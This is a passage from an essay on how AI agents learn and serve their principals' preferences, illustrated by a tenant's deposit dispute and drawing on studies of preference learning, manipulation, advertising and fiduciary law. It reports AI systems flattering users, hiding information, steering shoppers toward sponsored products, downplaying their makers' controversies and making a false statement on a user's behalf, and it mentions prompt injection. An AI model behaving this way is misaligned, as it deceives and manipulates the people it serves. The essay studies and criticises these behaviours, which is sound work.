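In the assistive version, the person asks for an option in each round, and the machine delivers either that option or a different one. She experiences and remembers the result. The machine observes what she asks for but not how much she enjoys each result.

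Suppose first that she already knows what she likes and only slips occasionally. The machine should then deliver whatever she has requested most often. If there are two options that differ in value by 1, and she asks for the better one 80% of the time, the machine's expected total loss, however long it serves her, is at most

1/(√0.8 − √0.2)² = 5

If she asks for the better one only 60% of the time, the limit rises to about 50, but the loss still stops growing eventually.

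The same policy can fail badly when she is still learning what she likes. For example, an agent might order coffee for someone whose usual brand is always worth 6 to her. A new brand is worth 10 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 8. She tries the new brand first, then asks for whichever has had the better average so far. There is a 20% chance that her first bag is bad and she goes back to her usual brand. An agent that copies her most frequent request, and breaks ties in favour of the latest, will then order the usual brand for ever. She loses an average of 2 points a bag, and the agent's confidence that she prefers the usual brand grows with each order. Chan and colleagues prove that early mistakes can become permanent in this way.

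The remedy is for the machine to explore for her by occasionally delivering each option, whatever she asks for, but less and less often over time. As she tries the new coffee now and then, she gradually corrects her opinion of it and starts asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair eventually chooses the best option nearly all the time, as long as she requests whichever option has been best so far more often than any other.

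They also trained machines to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person chose | Machine knew how she was learning | Machine assumed she already knew what she liked |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same option after a good result, another after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
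| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Promising options she had tried little | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A machine that wrongly assumed she knew her own tastes left her worse off in four cases out of five.

The person who switches after every bad result gained the most from good assistance. She chooses poorly alone, because one bad bag makes her abandon an excellent coffee. But the machine can tell from each request exactly whether she liked the last delivery, so it can keep the records she doesn't. With its help, she fell short of always having the best option by 3.5 points in total, almost matching the 3.2 of the near-optimal chooser acting alone. Across all the strategies tested, people whose requests revealed more about the best option did better with assistance. An agent that talks can get this information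 more simply by asking her how the coffee was.

The learners were simulated and followed simple strategies, and Chan and colleagues found that a machine trained to help one kind of learner often harmed another. Nobody yet knows which kind real people resemble. The approach also depends on small, repeated decisions, such as which coffee to send each week. An agent cannot put the tenant through a trial dispute to find out how much she minds.

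A machine may also mistake a person's attitude for an error. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) describes a machine that corrected for a simulated person's aversion to risk. When the riskier option paid better, average returns rose from 82.0 to 84.1, which was not statistically significant, while an unbiased chooser got 100.4. When the safer option paid better, the correction reduced returns from 161.4 to 159.2. A tenant who takes a certain £300 over a likely £500 may be misjudging the odds, or she may value certainty, and correcting her would help only in the first case.

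### Features to state, see or have explained

People can also learn what they want during a conversation, without experiencing the result. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models this with CoPref, which divides product features into three kinds, using terms from economics.

| Kind of feature | Example | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | Ask her |
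| Experience | A style she will recognise when she sees it | Show her examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain the difference |

At each point in the conversation, the simulated user has preferences about some features and none about the rest. She forms a preference about another feature when the agent takes the right action. Asking about a fabric she has never heard of does not give her a preference, however well the agent has calculated the value of asking.

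A deposit dispute involves all three kinds. The tenant can say when she needs the money. She may not know how she would feel about the correspondence until she reads a typical exchange between a tenant and a landlord. She needs someone to explain compensation for an unprotected deposit.

Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The agent asked about ten features, and participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 needed help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that drew the same kind of response from everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

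The researchers recruited participants by word of mouth, and most were young. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so it shows that help lets people answer, but not that they would give the same answer a week later or after seeing different examples.

The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated shoppers, with 100 shoppers for each category. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then. The agent and shopper succeed if she picks her target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

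| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, so searching was not the main problem. The team averaged only 27.6% when the shopper had to form her preferences in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with shoppers who also needed examples and explanations.

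The agents' instructions described the three kinds of feature, but no agent explained technical features unprompted. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to have shoppers confirm something they had already said, and in 37% of conversations it stopped after two turns to search. No agent developed more than 54% of a shopper's preferences on average, even for clothes. Newer models may explain more, but better searching alone would not fix this.

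When complete descriptions of example items replaced GPT-4.1-mini's, shoppers formed 61% of preferences, up from 44%, and the team's accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Both models tested with the customer's purchase or rating history scored lower with it than without it in all three domains.

When the descriptions were complete and the shopper had formed all her preferences, she also picked the target more often than the agent did in its first recommendation. This somewhat supports telling the principal what she needs to know and then letting her choose.

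CoShop has weaknesses besides its simulated shoppers. A language model identified which features each agent had asked about, and it was right only 74% of the time. A more serious weakness is that CoShop assumes each shopper has a target item. Her preference on every feature is whatever that item has, so an explanation of fabrics always leads her to the "right" fabric, and a slanted explanation would work as well as a fair one. Preferences also never change once formed. Despite its name, CoPref models people who uncover a fixed preference, as the assistive bandit does. If the tenant has no fixed preference, she has no target, and a researcher can't score an agent by whether it found what she wanted.

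### What the four answers lose

Inferring works least well when the principal has no settled preference, because the agent has nothing to estimate. It can still predict what she would say in a particular situation, and the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang showed that past choices help. But a good prediction of which of two options she would choose may be a poor prediction of the price she would name. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned anyone inferring people's values to expect different results from bids than from choices. An agent that acts on a prediction of one response has in effect decided which way of asking her should determine the outcome.

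The value of asking a principal what she wants depends on whether she has a settled preference for her answer to report. Suppose the agent has confirmed that a tenant has a valid claim and told her about it. Of tenants in her position, 35% would accept the landlord's offer and 35% would dispute it, however the agent asked. The other 30% would accept if offered a direct choice, but if asked to name a sum, would give one that implies they should dispute. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that offers the direct choice and obeys the answer gets 0.65 × 300 = 195 on average if the choice reflects what people really want. If the sum reflects what they really want, the agent gets 0.35 × 300 − 0.3 × 700 = −105.

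If the mixed group has no prior preference, no further research could settle which figure is correct. The agent can avoid the problem by asking the question both ways and accepting only when the answers agree. This is worth 0.35 × 300 = 105 on either view, minus the burden of the second question. When the answers conflict, the agent can show her both and let her resolve the conflict. Most of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed revised their answers, though the interviewer pressed them harder the longer they held out.

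Telling before asking keeps much of its value, because she still needs to know the law. What it loses is the claim to be neutral. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent in medicine. If patients form their preferences while the doctor is explaining, the doctor can't claim only to supply facts and leave the decision to them. MacLean thought that doctors should accept this role consciously, avoid dominating the patient, and have a longer exchange with her than consent usually involves. (How far an agent could exploit the same role is a separate question.)

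For the tenant, such an exchange could start from what she already knows about herself. The agent could ask when she needs the money and how she coped with her last argument, show her what a typical dispute involves, and help her work out what this means for her choice. Slovic quotes researchers who estimate the value of environmental projects. They compare the person asking the questions to an architect who builds a defensible view with people, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers one. An agent working this way can still do it badly, for instance by ignoring something the tenant has said she can't live without.

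A conservative default loses least at first, because the agent can keep a claim alive without knowing what the principal wants. But part of the case for waiting is that the agent may learn more later, and a principal who has no preference yet won't form one just because time passes. A tenant who hears nothing for a month will be no closer to knowing whether she wants a dispute. A holding reply to the landlord gives her time to decide, but the agent has to use that time to show her what she would be deciding.

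## Whether the principal's answers can be manipulated

A tenant who works out what she wants while her agent explains the options may form a slanted preference if the explanation is slanted, and report it sincerely. If the agent then does as she asks, it carries out the choice it steered her towards, so asking her has not protected her.

### Telling manipulation from informing

Manipulation influences a person's choice by bypassing her judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about what this involves. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. Robert Noggle defines it as trying to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is unwarranted, such as more fear than a risk deserves.

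If an agent told the tenant that it was trying to frighten them out of a dispute, and succeeded anyway, the influence would not be hidden. This would still be manipulation on Noggle's account, but that account requires the manipulator to have standards and intentions, and it is unclear whether software has either.

AI researchers have therefore looked for definitions that do not mention intentions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) counts a machine as influencing a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. This is easy to state mathematically, but it covers teaching as well as trickery. It also treats silence as neutral, so an agent that said nothing while the tenant signed away her claim would not be influencing her, even though telling her about the claim might count as influence.

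A more usable test is to change which choice the agent has a reason to favour and keep everything else the same. If the agent then describes the options differently, it was choosing its words for their effect on the principal's decision. It is informing her if it would send the same message regardless of which choice that message made more likely.

Consider a hard case. The agent has confirmed that the landlord never protected the deposit, and could send either of two messages:

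- "The law entitles you to claim up to three times your deposit, and your landlord is offering you only part of it."
- "You could take your landlord to court for compensation, though it may take months and you might not win."

Suppose an agent can describe a landlord's offer to tenants in either of two messages, both true, and that 70 tenants in 100 would dispute the offer after reading the first and 40 after reading the second. The wording then decides whether at least 30 of them dispute it. That alone can't make either message manipulative, because the agent has to word the offer somehow and many tenants have no settled preference for the wording to match. But the agent is manipulating a tenant with true statements if it sends the first message because its maker takes a share of any compensation, or the second because its maker also sells software to landlords.

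An agent that picks the first message because it predicts that she will be better off disputing still fails the test, for much the same reason that Montgomery's obstetrician was wrong to stay silent about a risk because of what she thought her patients would choose. Some people will find this too strict, since friends choose encouraging words all the time. But the agent can easily give her a balanced account and then say openly that it would dispute the offer and why, so that she can weigh its recommendation instead of being swayed by a choice of words she doesn't know about.

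The test does not detect an agent with a fixed slant, such as one that makes every lawsuit sound terrible no matter who benefits. To detect such a slant, a developer would also have to compare what people choose after the agent's message with what they choose after a fuller account.

### An agent that can change what she wants

Most assistance games treat the person's goal as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead give her several possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects how she judges outcomes, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. Each state has its own reward function, a rule that scores everything the machine might do. The machine's actions can change her state. An action may score well in one state and badly in another, and the model does not specify which state's score to use.

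In their simplest example, a machine can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he believes them in the next round. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. The scores are as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the machine tries to maximise the total of Bob's scores, with each round scored by the preferences he has in that round. Over H rounds, leaving him alone scores 10H. Showing him the theories every time scores −100 in the first round and +100 in each later one, a total of 100H − 200. Leaving him alone gives the higher total over two rounds (20 against 0), but showing him the theories gives the higher total over three (100 against 30). With three rounds, the machine therefore turns him into a believer, although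 at the start he wanted it never to do so.

A second example from Carroll and colleagues, with exactly the same scores, complicates the case for respecting the original Bob. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would object to converting Bob but approve of nudging Diana, and no rule that looks only at the scores can agree with both judgments.

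Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give the machine. Another of their examples, in the table, is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one.

| What the machine tries to satisfy | What it does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each round | Converts him, given three rounds or more | Rewards making people easier to please |
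| Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even with one round | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob as he is at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep a believer a believer, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Bob as he would have been in each round without the machine | Leaves him alone | Also pushes Derek into poetry |
| Bob in each round, with any change to his natural development forbidden | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |
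| Bob in the current round only | Leaves him alone | Ignores later harm, so it serves clickbait |
| One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the version | The designer has to pick |
| Every version of Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as if the machine did nothing | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |

They conclude that all eight either invite unwanted influence or are too risk-averse. Their examples are tiny, and they assume that the machine has full information about every version of the person, which no real agent has. But that assumption makes the machine's task easier, so missing information is not the only source of the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

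The last objective protects both the version of the tenant who would dispute the offer and the version who would let it go. That makes it look like the safest one for her, but it would let her claim expire in the earlier example with a deadline. Filing a claim was worth −50 either way. Doing nothing was worth −1,000 if she had a claim and would pursue it, and 0 if she would let it go. The objective rules out filing because it would leave one version of her 50 worse off, even though it would leave the other 950 better off.

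The second objective in the table, which depends only on Bob's final judgement, resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare finished answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward a model for winning approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

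Flattery can change what people are willing to do about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, a flattering chatbot made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly. An agent that told the tenant she was right to be furious could push her into a dispute she would otherwise have avoided, and she would probably be grateful for its support.

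### Why an agent that shares her goals may hide things

An agent can have a reason to limit what its principal sees even when their goals are identical. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. It defines interference as an action that shows the human less than an otherwise equivalent action would, and it identifies three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

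An assistant may remove options from what a person sees because it has no other way to communicate what it knows. In one example, a woman wants to install a program and sees a list of ten versions. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, and it can't talk to her. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever she picks will work.

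The assistant may also need to learn what its user likes. In a second example, it is trying to learn whether the user prefers computers with graphics processors, but only ordinary ones are available. It makes one of them look as if it has a graphics processor and observes which computer the user picks. In the tenant's case, the assistant would be inventing an offer from the landlord to see how she reacted.

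Finally, she may make fewer mistakes with less information. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. She can learn which is better and by how much from a long manual, or only which is better from a short summary. With the summary, she values the better setting at its average, 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that if she thinks the options differ by d, she picks the better one with probability e^d/(1 + e^d), so she errs more often when the options seem closer in value. Her expected value is then 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 with the summary and 0.5 × 1 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 7 × 0.999 = 3.86 with the manual.

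Emmons and colleagues prove that the first reason disappears if the assistant can send her messages freely, and the second if she can also reply. The tenant's agent can message her and she can reply, so it has no good excuse for doctoring a list or faking an offer. However, real messages take effort to read, and the third reason remains no matter how much the two communicate.

The third reason is also the easiest to abuse, because a company could defend hiding a valuable claim as a way of keeping things simple. The effect of filtering depends on whether the principal knows how the agent does it. A woman who knows that her assistant removes only incompatible programs learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. The tenant's agent should therefore tell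 her what kinds of option it leaves out, such as claims worth less than £20.

### Steering by the company behind the agent

Companies have begun to sell advertising in AI assistants. OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that better assistance can make advertising more valuable, but that users also lose more when adverts interfere with that assistance. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, agents get more data, trust and access, and even less responsibility.

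Maier and colleagues note that in an earlier trial, GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters by a factor of about 1.8 when given personal details about its opponents. That trial was about opinions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change what people choose when shopping. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A randomly chosen fifth of the books displayed were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

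| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

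The last column is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

The instruction to persuade was the main problem, rather than the conversation itself, since the neutral chatbot had about the same effect as the search page. Warnings and labels produced only a small drop, from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. This counts against the view that disclosure turns manipulation into honest advertising.

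The experiment also comes close to the test for manipulation suggested above. Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, the quality of the books cannot explain why the chatbots described them differently. Chatbots told to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats to unsponsored books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly. They were only 3 points more likely to invent claims about sponsored books. The neutral chatbot's descriptions hardly differed between sponsored and unsponsored books.

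Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot cast more doubt on the alternatives. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the doubt caused the choices, but it suggests that the tenant's agent could steer her without saying anything false. For example, it could describe the landlord's offer warmly and add that going to court is "also possible, though it can be slow".

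Salvi and colleagues think the persuasion produced real conviction, because people were about as willing to keep their book instead of taking $1 whichever version they had used. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. But nobody was offered a different book instead, so this can't show that they would have picked the same one without the chatbot. The stakes were also low, since more than 60% preferred the dollar. A tenant with hundreds of pounds to lose might resist persuasion harder, or she might resist less because she knows less about deposit law than keen readers know about novels.

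Models can also put a sponsor ahead of a customer without being told to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied how models handle such conflicts of interest, and Maier and colleagues repeated their experiments. The model acted as a booking assistant for a site with sponsorship deals. It saw two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200–1,500 and another for $500–700. Most of the 23 models in the original study recommended the expensive flight. In the repeat, ten freely available models did so in 47% of 1,000 trials, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. (That average depends on which AI system classified the replies, and two others put it at 65% and 71%.)

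GPT-3.5, an old model, recommended the sponsored flight, which was the worse deal, more often to richer customers. It did so in 10–15% of trials when the customer had $500 and in 88–93% when she had $200,000. The site's commission made almost no difference. An agent that has read the tenant's bank statements could likewise adjust its advice to what she can afford to lose.

When the sponsors were payday lenders, the ten models still promoted them in 96% of replies to a customer in financial distress. This figure comes from a keyword count that would also have included a few warnings against the lenders.

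Companies also have interests besides sales. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably AI systems treated news stories about different AI companies, and found that some systems downplay their own makers' controversies. The tenant's agent might do the same if she asked whether its maker had ever settled a lawsuit about bad advice.

Maier and colleagues found that customers could protect themselves with a simple request. When the customer asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight in only 1% of trials. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without the table cut the rate to 2.4%, so the price rule may account for most of the reduction. On GPT-4o, the customer's request reduced the rate from 45% to zero, while an instruction from the company to put customers first reduced it only to 26%.

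A traveller can ask for a table of flights because she knows there are others, and for a price rule because she knows she wants a cheap one. The tenant can't easily do the same, because a table of ways to answer the landlord helps her only if it includes the legal claim she has never heard of.

### False statements from the landlord or seller

The other party to a deal can mislead the agent, the principal or both. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks has warned that shopping agents risk outpacing consumer protections. A startup founder told CBS News that bad actors can trick agents into handing over a customer's personal information. An email might also contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its principal, an attack known as prompt injection.

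The landlord may only need to write that the deposit was protected and that the tenant has no claim. The agent should consider how likely he would be to write this if it were false.

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.8 that her claim is valid, as in the original example. A landlord who owes her money would deny it 90% of the time, and one who does not would deny it 95% of the time. After the denial, the probability is

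0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.79

The agent has learned almost nothing from the email. If it believes the email anyway, accepting the offer will seem to be worth 300, but at even odds that she would dispute, accepting is worth about −96. The agent should instead check with the deposit schemes, since the landlord does not write their records.

False statements can also reach the agent through the tenant's own answers. Renters told Generation Rent that some landlords threaten to claim more if a tenant disputes. If a tenant's landlord phoned that morning with such a threat, her "no, leave it" may be a reaction to the threat rather than a preference about disputes. The agent should ask what the landlord has told her and correct anything false before it acts on her answer. It should also take the threat seriously, because some landlords mean it.

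### How each answer can be exploited

All three sources of pressure can affect each of the four answers, but at different points.

| Answer | How someone can exploit it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | A landlord or seller plants misleading evidence in messages the agent reads, or the provider tilts the agent's guesses towards its own products | A second source for the facts, and a record of the evidence behind each guess |
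| Ask | The agent asks a leading question, or the landlord frightens her before she answers | Neutral wording, and a delay before acting on her answer |
| Tell before asking | The agent states only true facts but undersells or omits an option | A second source that lists the options independently, and a record of what the agent said |
| Conservative default | The landlord stalls until a deadline passes, or the provider sets a default that suits itself | An independent check of deadlines, and a delay that applies to giving up claims but not to preserving them |

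Inferring the principal's preferences is the method most open to manipulation, because she never sees the step that went wrong. Informing her before asking what she prefers gives her more to check, but the book experiment showed that an agent can steer people by describing one option more favorably than the rest.

Each safeguard has a drawback. Neutral wording makes messages longer because the agent has to describe every option in similar detail. In the earlier example, telling the tenant about her claim and obeying her answer was worth 350t − 200, where t is the chance that she takes in the message. If a longer message reduced t from 80% to 70%, the value of doing this would drop from 80 to 45. The agent can limit the loss by keeping the descriptions equally short.

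Checking a second source takes time, and if it is another company's agent, that company may have to read her letters too. The second source also has to be independent of the first. Suppose the landlord's false email fools 30% of agents. Two agents whose mistakes are unrelated would both be fooled only 9% of the time, but two that read the same email and run on similar models might both be fooled nearly 30% of the time. The steering in the book experiment did not differ significantly between the five models, so switching to another company's model may not help much if that company also has a sponsor. An official register or an adviser at Citizens Advice is a better check.

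Independent tools also need access to platforms, which can refuse it. The law review article *consumer agents* (2026) describes Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. The startup failed after Twitter ended its free access. Other tools also ran into trouble, including a shopping assistant that looked for bargains.

A record of what the agent read, said and left out is easy to produce. But it contains private information, might help the landlord if he obtained it, and can't prevent a bad settlement unless someone reads it in time.

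A delay before irreversible acts postpones payment and may let a good offer lapse. Suppose the tenant has approved the landlord's offer and, as in the original example, the chance that this is a mistake is 0.4. Cancelling a mistaken settlement saves 700. If a two-day wait reduces her payoff by 10, it is worthwhile if she would catch more than about 3.6% of the mistakes (10/(0.4 × 700)).

That is a minimal requirement, but time alone may not be enough to meet it. Even when Salvi and colleagues told people which books the chatbot had been promoting, few changed their minds. The agent should therefore use the two days to get her an independent account of her options, including the ones it did not recommend.

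## Whether the principal can tell that she was badly served

If tenants could easily tell a good settlement from a bad one, a developer's first choice among the four answers would matter much less. Tenants would complain about agents that served them badly and switch to better ones, and other companies would copy whatever worked. If tenants can't tell, a company can keep using a bad method for years, so somebody else has to check.

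Competition can deter bad service even when most customers don't notice it. Suppose a company saves £20 per tenant by having its agent accept landlords' offers without looking up the law, but each tenant who finds out cancels a subscription worth £200 to the company. The company then loses money by skipping the legal research if more than 10% of tenants find out.

Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. The tenant will know at once if her agent starts a dispute she didn't want or sends her twenty questions in a day. But if it gives up a claim she has never heard of, she receives the landlord's money and sees nothing wrong. Complaints therefore push developers towards agents that ask little and settle quickly, even where such agents serve tenants worst.

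### A market in which agents did all the trading

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then posted listings on the company's Slack channels and haggled with one another. They never consulted the people they represented again, even to approve a deal, so they had to infer any preferences the interview had not covered.

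Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Nobody knew about this difference, or which version would count, until the end. The version that counted was an all-Opus market, where the agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants then met and exchanged the goods.

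| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | About 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher (not statistically significant) |
| Fairness of each deal, where 4 is the midpoint | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

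The price differences come from comparing the same items across versions of the market, and they are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Telling an agent to bargain harder made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for this. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Firmer instructions, at least of the kind people gave here, therefore could not have made up for a weak agent.

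### What the participants noticed

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four versions and ranked them. Of the 28 people whom Opus represented in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off.

This is suggestive, but 28 people are too few to establish it. The true share who would prefer the Opus result could plausibly be from about 42% to 76%, so the data are consistent both with people being unable to tell and with people usually being able to. Eight of the 69 participants never started the survey, and another nine did not finish it. All the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models.

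Some of the 11 may also have been right to prefer Haiku's result. The average person took part in five or six deals, so the price disadvantage came to less than $15, and someone whose Haiku agent found her a book she badly wanted could sensibly care more about the book. The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, and if those parties were the buyer and the seller, an agent that got good prices in both roles would move the average one way when it bought and the other way when it sold.

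These participants, though, had a much better chance of noticing than most principals do, because they could compare four results for the same belongings. The tenant will see one settlement and never learn what another agent would have got her. She also stands to lose more than $15, and if her landlord is a large company, it can probably afford the stronger agent.

One participant arrived to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but didn't know he had the board, which it could have learned by asking one question. The mistake was obvious to him and everyone else because he now had two identical snowboards. The owner of the bike would have had no such clue that $38 was a low price.

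An agent can also say false things on someone's behalf without her knowing. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human. The outing went ahead and nobody minded, but a false statement in a letter to the landlord could hurt the tenant's case, and she might never read the letter.

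When the researchers asked people whether they would pay for a service like this, 46% said yes. This shows that they enjoyed the experience, which they could judge, but it is much weaker evidence that their agents got them good prices.

### Whether anyone owes her loyalty

A long-standing legal remedy for people who cannot judge the quality of an expert's work is to make the expert a fiduciary. A lawyer who takes secret commissions is in breach even if the client never finds out. Scholars disagree about whether this remedy already applies to AI agents, and to whom.

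Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. She gets what she asked for within her budget and may never learn of the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

They argue that software is not an agent in the legal sense, because the law disciplines human agents with penalties that software cannot suffer. They want developers to train models to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless. Loyalty would rule out secret deals, and also choices that serve the model's values instead of the buyer's. In another of their examples, an agent passes over the cheapest phonograph because another seller has pledged to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values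 in the model's training, so the buyer pays more for a preference that isn't hers.

Training a model to be loyal to its user is difficult because others also give it orders. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a position paper on agency law, makes this its main objection to treating an AI system as anyone's legal agent. The companies that train a model, host it and build products on it all shape what it does, so it cannot give one user undivided loyalty. Removing everyone else's instructions would be worse, since the agent would then help its user commit fraud.

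According to that paper, the only plausible legal agent is the company offering the service, which would have to take full responsibility for whatever its software did. Its example is a literary agency that uses AI to pitch new authors' books and favours publishers it has partnerships with. The agency would plainly be disloyal, and a court could make it repay its gains, but an author would struggle to find out that a better publisher had been available.

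Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, is more confident that existing law can deal with such a company. He argues that courts have always identified new fiduciary relationships from the facts, and that they can do so for AI without waiting for legislation. A court would look at how the company markets the system, how it is designed, what the system tells users about itself and how far they rely on it. The duties would fall on the company that offered the user the system, and would cover only the job it took on. On this view, a tenant whose agent introduced itself as her deposit adviser would have a stronger case than one using a general email assistant.

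Much depends on whether the company can escape these duties through its terms of service. Marks says boilerplate should not be enough. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that courts generally let people agree to narrower duties, and that users of large platforms click "accept" without any real power to bargain. The exceptions come from statutes, such as the California law that forbids licensed talent agencies from splitting their fees with employers. The New York and Wisconsin decisions on lawyers' duty to inform their clients also support that paper's more pessimistic view, since the clients in both cases lost because their agreements were narrow.

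Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four left the user to bear most of the risk of relying on the system, and none accepted a duty of loyalty or care. Greenwood contrasts this with companies that sell software to law firms, which often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent because the firm could otherwise lose the legal protection for its clients' secrets. This shows that a software company can accept such duties and stay in business. But law firms know which promises to demand, while a tenant who has never heard of fiduciary duties will not look for them when choosing an agent.

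### Writing the duty into a statute

Genasci Smith and colleagues, who expect less of the courts than Marks does, published their proposal for a statutory duty of loyalty in August 2026. Besides getting the user's consent for certain high-stakes actions, the companies that develop and deploy agents would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions
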